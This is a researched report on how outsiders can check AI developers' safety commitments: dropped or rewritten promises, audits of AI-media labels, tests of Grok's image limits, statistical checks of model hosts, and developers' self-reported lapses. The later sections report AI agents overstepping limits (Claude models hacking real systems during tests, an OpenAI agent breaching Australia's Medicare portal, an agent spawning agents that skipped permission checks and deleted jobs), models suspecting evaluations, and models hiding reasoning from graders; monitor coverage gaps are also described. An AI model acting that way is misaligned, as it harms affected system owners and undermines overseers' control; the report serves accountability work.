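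xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) appeared six days later and reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI released the model anyway. It explained that it intended the model for coding agents and did not expect wide use as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". It also suggested that the rate might be partly due to its safety training, which teaches the model to answer every query that does not clearly express a prohibited intent.

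The August framework has no exception for coding models. Elsewhere in the model card, xAI says it ran most of the usual tests on Grok Code Fast 1 because people can use it as a general-purpose chat model. The sentence in the framework that sets the limit is unqualified, although xAI could point out that the framework introduces MASK as an example of a benchmark it "may use". This is the clearest breach among the disputes described here, because the promise, the measurement and the decision to release all come from xAI's own documents. The promise was voluntary, since California's law had not yet taken effect.

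In December 2025, xAI repeated the limit in the framework it wrote to comply with that law, again without an exception. Gallagher reports that another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. By April 2026, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company was using a modified version of the MASK dataset, and scores on that version can't safely be compared with a limit set for the original.

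In the version that took effect on June 30, 2026, xAI's passages on loss of control and on accepting risk give neither the MASK limit nor any other number. A future model that scored 71.9% would no longer contradict those passages.

The old limit was precise and so easy to check, but meeting it would not have shown much about catastrophic risk either. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique written two weeks after the August version, argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

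The Midas Project has since made a simpler allegation about Grok. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, it argued that SpaceXAI may have broken California law by releasing Grok 4.5 in July 2026 without a transparency report. The newsletter includes no reply from SpaceXAI.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic changed a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy before the condition that would trigger it had occurred. That policy stayed voluntary when the company wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. Anthropic praised the law when it announced the framework, saying the law ensured that companies could not "quietly" abandon their commitments as models became more capable or competition intensified.

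In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its safety policy's commitment to pause if it could not meet the policy's safety thresholds. Gallagher reports two explanations from inside the company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced a ruinous slowdown while rivals kept building. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

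Karnofsky's explanation suggests that the more burdensome a promised action is, the more reason a developer has to conclude that the trigger has not occurred. A list of statements won't reveal this drawback of strict promises. OpenAI did give Astra its highest cyber rating, so companies sometimes accept such burdens. But that rating required stronger safeguards and still allowed a release, whereas Anthropic's old policy could have stopped development altogether.

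The Midas Project's complaint concerns how Anthropic divided its promises between its voluntary policy and its compliance framework. Gallagher calls the framework much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations for them. Anthropic says the framework does explain its approach to mitigations. Both can be true, since a company can explain an approach without promising particular steps.

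Anthropic's removal of the pause commitment counts as a rewritten promise, and senior staff discussed the reasons in public. But the commitment was part of the voluntary policy, so SB 53's rules for changing a statutory framework did not protect it.

### Archives of policy versions

These comparisons require the old texts, and some developers keep their own records. Google DeepMind lists four dated versions of its framework, so a checker can see that version 3.0 was current when the Deep Think update appeared. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the April 2026 version was the only one without a press release, so anyone relying on announcements would have missed it.

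OpenAI promises a changelog for its statutory framework, and the Astra system card also has one. By September 29 the card's changelog had six entries, none of which added risk tiers. One corrected results from a misconfigured health evaluation, and another recorded the removal of a plot comparing models. Someone who first opened the card in October could learn from the changelog that the plot had existed, but would need an earlier copy of the card to see it.

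Outside archives are a useful second record because they don't depend on what a company chooses to mention. ConductAtlas (2026) saves time-stamped copies of policy pages, each with a hash, a string of characters calculated from the content. Even a small edit changes the hash, so edits are easy to detect.

Detecting an edit is easier than knowing whether it matters. On September 4, 2026, ConductAtlas recorded a change to the web page for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but OpenAI had only replaced one related link with another. Five days later the page lost a title header. ConductAtlas tracks that announcement page, but the commitments are in a separate PDF, so OpenAI could replace the PDF without triggering an alert.

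Summaries can mislead too. ConductAtlas' *Tiered Model Risk Classification System* describes a four-tier scheme that includes persuasion and autonomous replication. The PDF it summarizes has three tiers, and its categories include harmful manipulation and loss of control. A checker who relied on the summary would search the Astra card for ratings that OpenAI never promised. It is safer to save the PDF itself and the system card on the day of each release.

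### Why repeated assurances add little

A long list of statements can look like a lot of evidence. Suppose a checker starts out 60% confident that a safeguard is running, and that the company is twice as likely to say so when it is running as when it is not. Out of 1,000 such cases, the safeguard would be running in 600. If the company makes the statement in 80% of those cases and in 40% of the other 400, it makes 480 true statements and 160 false ones. The statement is true in 480 of the 640 cases where it appears, so the checker's confidence should rise to 75%.

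The same calculation is shorter using odds. A confidence of 60% is odds of 3 to 2, and one statement doubles them to 3 to 1. Five independent statements double them five times, to 48 to 1, or 98%.

Statements are independent here if, once we know whether the safeguard is running, seeing one doesn't change how likely the others are to appear. Five copies of one internal briefing are not independent, because they all appear in the same 640 cases. The safeguard runs in 480 of those, so confidence stays at 75% however many copies there are.

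The assumption that the company is twice as likely to make the statement when the safeguard runs as when it doesn't may be too generous. If the company is only 1.2 times as likely, five independent statements raise confidence from 60% to 79%. If it is equally likely to make the statement either way, confidence stays at 60%.

OpenAI's web page of September 1 and system card of September 3 describe Astra's Critical rating for cyber capability in nearly identical words because both report the same assessment. OpenAI also told *Fortune* in both February and September that it was confident in its compliance with SB 53. A company accused of breaking the law would probably say this whether or not it had complied.

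Companies can also copy from one another. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 and xAI's of June 2026 contain the same two consecutive sentences about accepting risk, including the promise to "review the risk tiers", though xAI does not define any tiers in that passage. One company may have copied the other, or both may have used a common source, so a checker should not count the two passages as independent evidence of good practice.

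An admission that reflects badly on a developer can be stronger evidence than several assurances. OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes the model harder to monitor. A company has little reason to publish such a finding unless it believes the finding is true. If a company is ten times as likely to make an admission when it is true as when it is false, the admission alone raises a reader's confidence in the claim from 60% to 94%.

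A checker who is 75% confident about whether a safeguard is running needs evidence from people or instruments that observe it separately, such as a complete access log or a customer's own test, to become 98% confident.

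## Testing systems in use

Testing a product as a customer is far easier than getting an access log, since anyone with an account can do it. The tester works out what the product should do if the promise holds, uses it as an ordinary customer would, and records what happens. The result doesn't depend on what the developer chooses to publish, and it reflects the work of every company between the developer and the user. But safeguards differ between apps, countries and resellers, so a pass in one place is weak evidence of a pass in another.

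### Labels on AI-made media

On paper, developers do best at marking AI-made sound and images. Wang and colleagues gave this White House commitment their highest average score, 92%. The industry's main tool for this is Content Credentials, a standard for attaching a record to a file that shows how it was made and which AI system was used. Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok belong to C2PA, the coalition behind the standard. Once a developer attaches the record, a social media platform can read it and show viewers a label.

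In October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested this chain with one video. Reporters made the video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that the file contained the record, and posted it to eight platforms with default settings. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, which appeared in a description they had to click to open and did not mention AI.

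OpenAI had marked the file as promised, so a scorer working from its documents would have been right to award the point. But the version of Sora for software developers added neither the record nor a visible watermark. Among the platforms, TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would label AI video, Meta and Pinterest had promised labels only for images, and Snapchat had no apparent link to the standard. The missing label therefore counts against TikTok but not Snapchat, which had made no such promise. Google replied that adoption would take time.

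A test with one video can show that a system fails, but not how often. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, measured how often platforms label AI content by publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks in autumn 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best with images, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, so poor coordination between companies can't be the whole explanation. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and called labelling a work in progress.

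The 33% rate is compatible with the 92% score for documents, because Indicator counted the labels that reached viewers.

By March 2026 every platform except Instagram had improved at labelling AI-generated content, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. The test files this time came from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

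*AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), from the news industry standards body IPTC, gives the technical explanation. OpenAI and Google stored the information in a C2PA record, while Meta used an older field for photo details. LinkedIn read only C2PA records, so it recognised everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both formats but could not interpret Google's more complex records, so it recognised files from OpenAI and Meta. Each platform could therefore handle files from two of the three companies, consistent with their shared rate of 67%. An audit that used only Meta's images would have put Pinterest far ahead of LinkedIn, so a platform's rate means little unless the auditor reports which tools made the test files.

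Auditors can also look for AI images that other people have posted. When AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, checked search results this way, it found labels on about half of the AI content on TikTok and 23% on Instagram, although the Instagram figure is only three posts out of 13. This approach picks up images from tools that add no marker, but auditors first have to decide which images are AI-made, and they can be wrong.

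Platforms publish their own figures. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* page reports how many posts carry its "AI info" label. That total can't be used to work out what share of AI posts the safeguard covers, because nobody knows how many went unlabelled.

The audits are already becoming outdated as platforms change how they handle AI content. In May 2026 YouTube made its labels more prominent and began detecting realistic AI content automatically (Black Enterprise, *YouTube, LinkedIn And Substack Crack Down On AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Instagram has since put more of the responsibility for labelling on the people who post (Hutchinson, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, 2026), and Facebook is limiting the reach of unlabelled AI content (Hutchinson, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*, 2026). An auditor who posts an undeclared AI image to Instagram now breaks the platform's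 rules, and the company could blame the auditor for the missing label.

Since August 2, 2026, California has required companies whose AI generators have more than a million monthly users to offer the public a tool that detects their own output. Duties for large online platforms, platforms that host AI generators, and device makers follow in 2027 and 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). For *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies. Seven companies appeared to have none, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator. Because Indicator estimated user numbers from web traffic, the missing detectors justify an inquiry but do not yet prove that the seven companies broke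 the law.

### Grok's image editing

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photos of real women and some children into sexualised images on X, Musk's social network. On January 9, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still offered it for free.

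X announced further limits on January 14. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X said it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, for all users. X also said it was blocking the generation of such images "via the Grok account and in Grok in X" wherever they are illegal. X did not mention the app or the website in either sentence.

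Nine journalists tested Grok's limits on sexualised images for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another, asked for sexualised versions, and invented scenarios in which the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16, and with 29 of 43 on January 27 and 28, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carried the Reuters findings.

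The later batch is better evidence, because X may still have been introducing the limits during the earlier one. The fall from 82% to 67% may not mean Grok improved between the batches. With so few requests, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, and the reporters may not have repeated the same requests. They also sent identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which all refused. This suggests that current technology can refuse such requests. X and xAI did not address detailed questions, and xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

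For CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026), journalists tested on January 26 whether Grok would digitally undress a reporter in photos, with the reporter's consent. Grok complied in both the standalone app and the tool for verified users on X. It did so on a device in Britain and again when the journalists routed their connection through Belgium and the United States.

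| Where people use Grok | What X announced on January 14 | What testers found |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's public account on X | No editing of real people into revealing clothing, for any user | Far fewer sexualised images |
| Grok elsewhere on X | Blocking where such images are illegal | Still complied for a verified user on January 26 |
| Standalone app and website | Nothing | Still complied, with more explicit results than on X |

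*AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports that about half of a sample of 20,000 images the public account made around New Year showed people in minimal clothing. By January 13 and 14, the share was below 10%. Most of the drop therefore came before X's statement could have had much effect, and the paid-only limit of January 9 may explain part of the drop.

Read literally, X's statement is consistent with more of these test results than the headlines suggest. The journalists got most of their results outside the public account, where X had promised less. X could also dispute the British result on its platform by arguing that its block on generating illegal images did not yet have to cover Britain. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, noted that sharing such images without consent was already illegal but that creating them would become so only on February 6.

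X's safety team had said that only paying subscribers would be able to create or edit images with Grok. On the afternoon of January 15, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still edit an image by clicking on it and choosing the edit button. A tester who only asked the Grok account would have missed this second route.

Other tests show how much results depend on the tester's choices. According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, a reporter for The Verge found that Grok readily sexualised photos of him in the app, on X and on the website. A tester who used only photos of women might have concluded that the limits worked. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that in June 2026 *WIRED* found Grok was still hosting sexualised fakes of famous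 women. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked the prompts *WIRED* tried, while Gemini refused one and complied with another.

### What X told regulators

Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on January 12. Three days later, Ofcom wrote in an update that "X has said" it had measures in place to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images. A law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026) reported that Ofcom had "confirmed" the measures, although Ofcom had only repeated the company's claim. According to reports cited by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), people in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear on the morning the update appeared.

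Regulators also had the least power over the versions of Grok with the weakest safeguards. Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, so Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. The investigation described in the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) covers Grok's use within X, and a spokesperson told CBS News that the law did not extend to the separate app. Britain's data protection regulator, however, opened an investigation into both X and xAI.

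Ofcom has since begun testing as a user. On February 17 it announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), which it has updated several times, says that researchers would use Ofcom-managed accounts and devices in February and March. Giving notice is fair to the company but gives it a chance to behave better for those accounts during those weeks. Ofcom plans to check several platforms from summer 2026, using accounts that nobody can trace to it where the research requires them.

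Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) listed the case as still open in its latest update, on October 14. Ofcom had found that, under specific conditions, accounts without an age check could see pornography that X was supposed to restrict. X fixed this after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom has made no findings on Grok, nine months after journalists published theirs.

### Which model a hosting company serves

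Some developers publish their models' weights, and other companies sell access to copies. These companies can cut costs by quantising a model, which means storing its weights less precisely, and they don't always tell customers. The safety results in a system card describe the original model and may not hold for the quantised one.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes how customers can check whether a host is running a model's published weights. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the weights. A model can answer the same question in several ways, so one pair of different answers doesn't show that the models differ. The tester therefore collects many answers from each and checks whether both sets could have come from the same model.

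Comparing the sets requires a measure of the distance between them. Gao and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy, which starts from a score for how similar two answers are, such as the number of positions at which their text matches. The squared distance is the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average similarity within the host's set, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, answers should be as similar across the sets as within them, so the distance should be close to zero.

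Suppose the prompt has only two answers, yes and no, and a pair of answers scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reference model answers yes 90% of the time and the host's model 50%. Two reference answers match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), two host answers match 50% of the time, and a reference answer and a host answer also match 50% of the time. The squared distance is 0.82 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32.

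Chance can also produce a gap, so the tester computes a p-value, the probability of a distance at least this large if the models were the same. One way to compute it is to pool the answers, split them at random into two new sets, and measure the distance again, repeating this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of random splits at least as far apart as the real sets. If one model answers yes nine times out of ten and the other five times out of ten, the p-value is about 14%, too high to justify an accusation. With forty answers from each model in the same proportions, it falls below 0.1%.

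Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. At the usual 5% threshold, 31 services using the published weights would produce one or two false alarms, so chance can't explain the result. The test doesn't reveal the cause, which might be quantisation, extra training, a watermark or a software fault. It also misses some changes. In trials with deliberately altered models, using about ten answers per prompt, its median detection rate was 77%.

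A host that wants to avoid detection can make the test much weaker. Cai and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that tests based only on text have trouble detecting when a host quantises the model or substitutes another for only some requests. If the host in the example uses the other model for a quarter of requests, the gap between the two sets of probabilities shrinks to a quarter and the squared distance to a sixteenth, from 0.32 to 0.02, so the tester needs far more answers to tell it from chance. Cai and colleagues got better results from the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word, but many services don't reveal them.

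Hosts might also recognise a tester who asks the same question forty times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2025) presents a method that looks more like ordinary use. For each prompt, the tester takes one answer from the host and ranks it among many answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the models are the same, the host's answers should be spread evenly across the ranks. Clustering at one end indicates a different model.

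Developers can also test the companies that host their models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, published its K2 Vendor Verifier in 2025. It sends the same requests to Moonshot's own service and to other hosts, then compares how often the model calls a tool, such as a search function, and whether it fills in the tool's inputs correctly. A 2026 successor, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, adds tests of settings, image reading and long answers, where small faults can build up. Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades, but it publishes the code so they can run the tests themselves.

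These methods check the model, not the system around it. A developer may run a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests, and a host could serve the correct weights without that filter. Harmless test prompts would not reveal that it is missing, so a tester checking safeguards also has to send prompts the filter should block.

### Limits of outside tests

A test with no failures is weaker evidence that a safeguard works than it seems. If a safeguard fails on 3% of requests, a tester who tries it 100 times still has about a 5% chance of seeing no failure. On a service that receives a million such requests a day, the safeguard would fail 30,000 times a day.

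Customers also can't test the strongest models while developers are using them only internally, before release. Nor can they check promises about weight security or staff access, which concern systems that no customer sees. Testing Gemini can't show whether Google ran the evaluations it said it ran before the Deep Think update.

Results can go out of date within weeks, because a company can change a hosted model or filter without announcing it. Cheap tests that run continuously can partly solve this problem. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) showed that testers can detect very small changes to a model by repeatedly requesting a single token (a word or part of one) and recording its probability. When they detect a change, they can rerun the slower safety tests.

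The model may also notice the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when their software recognised an official test, but an AI model could do something similar without any engineer intending it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That figure comes from tests of whether a model behaves safely when given chances not to, and such tests can look more artificial than a customer's request to edit a photo. Suspicion alone doesn't invalidate a result, since a model might suspect a test just as often in ordinary use, or behave the same way whether or not it suspects one. To find out, testers would have to compare its behaviour in tests with records of real use, which the developer holds.

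## Lapses that developers report themselves

Customers can't see the tools that a developer's contractors use, the AI agents its staff run, or most of the tests a model goes through before release. The developer has logs of many of these, and sometimes publishes what it finds, including its own failures. Such a report can contain dates, numbers and causes that no outsider could work out, but the developer decides where to look and what to publish.

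### Eleven months without filters

In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with protections called ASL-3, designed to stop people with basic scientific training from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's safeguards report, published at the time, lists real-time classifiers first. These are AI models that read a conversation as it happens and block dangerous biology. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still promises to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers".

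On August 14, 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that until April 2026 the classifiers had not run on the company's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to the report's figures as given in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

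A software flag meant for internal use caused the lapse by turning off both the blocking and the logging of the classifiers' warnings. As a result, no contractor was blocked and no reviewer received an alert. The number of logged warnings from these platforms would have been zero whether or not any of the 50,000 contractors had misbehaved.

Anthropic also missed the gap in its written risk assessment. In February 2026, while the filters were still off, it published its first Risk Report and rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low. The company now writes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". METR's outside review (2026) did not catch the omission because it covered only the report's section on automated research. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026), Anthropic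 discovered the problem some time after publishing the report.

### What the old transcripts showed

Because no warnings had been logged, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who use the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Anthropic's staff then read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming group. They found no clear case of worrying misuse, but a handful of conversations had potential for both harmless and harmful use.

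This is good evidence about the 62 transcripts and weaker evidence about the red-teaming ones. The Risk Report acknowledges in a footnote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's questions about weapons would have looked like ordinary work. If ten of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had come from such a person, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time.

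The first step of the review could also have missed things. Sonnet 5 looked at what people typed, so it might not have flagged someone who split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, describes a search of retained transcripts, which would exclude any the company no longer had.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. Its main argument is that serious help with a biological weapon takes weeks of sustained work with a model, whereas most of these conversations were short. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) doubts part of this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, arguing that someone stuck on one step might need only one conversation to get past it. The objection is reasonable, but such a person would also have needed a contractor's job and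 a question that Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Serious harm looks unlikely, though the review can't exclude it.

The figure of 133 million exchanges deserves more trust than the finding that nobody clearly misused the models, because the figure is an admission against the company's interest. The finding comes from a search that Anthropic designed and ran itself, and an outsider would need the transcripts to confirm it.

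Anthropic has since changed its February rating from very low to low because it had left a large group of users out of the assessment, not because its models were more capable than it had thought. After finding the omission, the company also concluded that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which is probably more useful to know than either rating. According to The Next Web, most of the press coverage led with a separate rating for misalignment, which had risen by the same step.

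The platforms had another problem in April 2026, when Anthropic confirmed, after an outside tip, that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, which they could reach for about two weeks with no biological classifiers in place. Nobody took model weights or customer data. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the unauthorised access had been available for several weeks.

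### Late evaluations

Some lapses are much smaller. Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. In October 2024, it reported on a page it still maintains (Anthropic, 2026) that its latest round of tests had finished three days late.

The delay did no obvious damage, and Anthropic says it allowed better testing. More importantly, Anthropic admits in the same notice that some of the evaluations left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without them, a test can make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. Anthropic judged that a substantial underestimate was unlikely.

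It also reported two cases in which its practice may have departed from the wording of its policy. It had replaced placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, although one reading of the policy required an update. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy mentioned for models scaled up sixfold, because its methods could not support confident predictions that far ahead.

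Anthropic published these admissions together with a new policy that extended the interval to six months. Under that policy, the tests that were three days late would have been almost three months early. The company's reason for the change, that a tight deadline leads to rushed and worse tests, is plausible. But a checker should still record that Anthropic broke a commitment and then rewrote it, because the tests were late under the policy in force at the time. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better way to track whether it complied with them. Of these two changes, only better tracking makes a future lapse easier to find.

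### Tests that misdescribed themselves

Evaluators usually measure how well a model can hack by giving it an invented target inside a sealed environment. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests. Claude was told it had no internet access, but the environment, run by an outside company, was connected to the internet by mistake.

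Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Falsely telling the models that they were in a simulation also made the results harder to interpret, because a model told this may treat signs of a real network as part of the exercise. In one test, the invented target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models reasoned their way into keeping a convenient belief and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task, but that the set-up contributed.

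Anthropic now asks evaluators to write limits as instructions rather than descriptions. If somebody leaves a connection open, "You do not have internet access" becomes false, but "You should not access the internet" remains a valid limit. It also asks them to check the configuration before every evaluation and monitor each run as it happens. Previously, apart from some high-risk tests, it had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

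Anthropic started looking for these incidents only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a sealed test environment. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote in a follow-up letter that the earliest incident dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and Casar's office asked whether the company could now affirm that there were no others.

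The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later, much wider search brought the total to four, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected. Publishing the size of each search was useful because it let readers see how little the first count had covered.

### The months before Australia knew

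By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

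Both descriptions can be right. A government that doesn't know about a breach can't examine its own records, warn anyone, or judge for itself whether the effects were minor. Public disclosure months later may help researchers and other developers, but it comes too late for the people who run the affected system. A checker should therefore record separately when a developer told the public and when it told the victim.

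### Why the legal deadlines would not have helped

| Lapse | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters off for contractors | May 2025 to April 2026 | After the February 2026 report | The public, August 14, 2026 |
| Late evaluations | By October 2024 | By October 2024 | The public, October 15, 2024 |
| Internet open during tests | From April 2026 | Late July 2026 | The public, July 30, 2026 |
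| Medicare portal breach | June 2026 | By September 2026 | The Australian government, September 2026 |

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. Anthropic disclosed the test incidents a week after its review began on July 23, which is within California's limit but not within 72 hours. It took far longer to disclose the contractor lapse. Even if Anthropic discovered that lapse on the last day of April, 106 days passed before the Risk Report appeared, about seven times California's limit.

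But the limits probably did not apply. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries caused by stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A filter that is off for eleven months with no known harm does not meet that definition, and neither does the Medicare breach, based on the prime minister's description of its effects. The late evaluations predate the law. The EU's duty to report "without undue delay" also applies to serious incidents, not to safeguards that fail without consequence.

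The time limits for reporting also start only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that takes eleven months to notice a failure and one day to report it has met the deadline. For the lapses in the table, most of the period in which someone could have been harmed passed before the developer knew anything was wrong, and a shorter deadline would not have changed that.

The contractor lapse became public through Anthropic's voluntary policy of publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. A regular schedule gives a company a place to disclose lapses, but also lets it hold news back until the next report. Requiring developers to report any long failure of a promised safeguard, whether or not it caused harm, would close this gap in the state laws. However, it would also give developers a reason not to look too closely for failures, unless the law also penalised slow detection.

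### The lapses nobody hears about

The number of lapses a developer publishes depends on how many it has, what share of them it finds, and what share of those it publishes. Suppose one developer has 10 lapses in a year, finds 8 and publishes all 8. Another has 40, finds 10 and publishes 2. The second developer has four times as many lapses, but anyone who ranks the two by published lapses will think it is safer.

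The Next Web observed that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own safeguards. This doesn't show whether rivals' safeguards are better or worse. Mowshowitz wrote that the report slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all. He made this conditional on Anthropic not leaving out the worst, which readers of the report have no way to check.

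There is some discouraging evidence about what share of its own lapses Anthropic finds. An outsider's tip exposed the contractors' unauthorised use of models, and bad news from another company prompted the search for the test incidents. ai.rud.is highlights a third case, in which an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. People found out because of the damage, so a similar agent that did something less conspicuous might still be undiscovered.

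Monitoring often covers only a sample of activity. Anthropic's more thorough monitor, which checks both prompts and answers, covers 25% of the potentially consequential actions taken by its most common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. If a problem appeared in ten exchanges within that other traffic, this monitor would have about a 2% chance of checking at least one of them. A lighter monitor, which checks only the model's output, covers more. After both monitors filter out likely false alarms, researchers read around 50 cases a week.

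People can also dismiss a correct warning, and a company that counts only confirmed problems would miss these errors. Anthropic checks the environments in which it trains its models, because a badly built task can teach a model to cheat. In spring 2026, it froze changes to the environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for repair. It later found that human reviewers had treated some accurate flags as false alarms and left flawed environments in use for longer than they should have.

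Some errors come back after a developer thinks it has fixed them. A model graded on its written reasoning may learn to hide it, so Anthropic tries to keep that reasoning from affecting rewards in training. More than once, the company believed it had removed nearly all leaks of reasoning into rewards and then found others, which affected an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. It also found that it had again trained models on transcripts it had meant to exclude, because the filters had been misconfigured for several model generations. A developer's statement that it has fixed a problem is evidence of a repair, but these cases suggest waiting for a later check before recording the problem as closed.

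Anthropic does not publish everything it finds. Before publishing its chapter on misalignment, it gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had the model check whether the draft left out anything important. The 24-minute review was largely favourable, but it criticised Anthropic for entirely redacting one of the most informative incidents, which it said could have been described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A review this short by a developer's own model is a poor substitute for an independent one, though its criticism of the developer is more credible than its praise.

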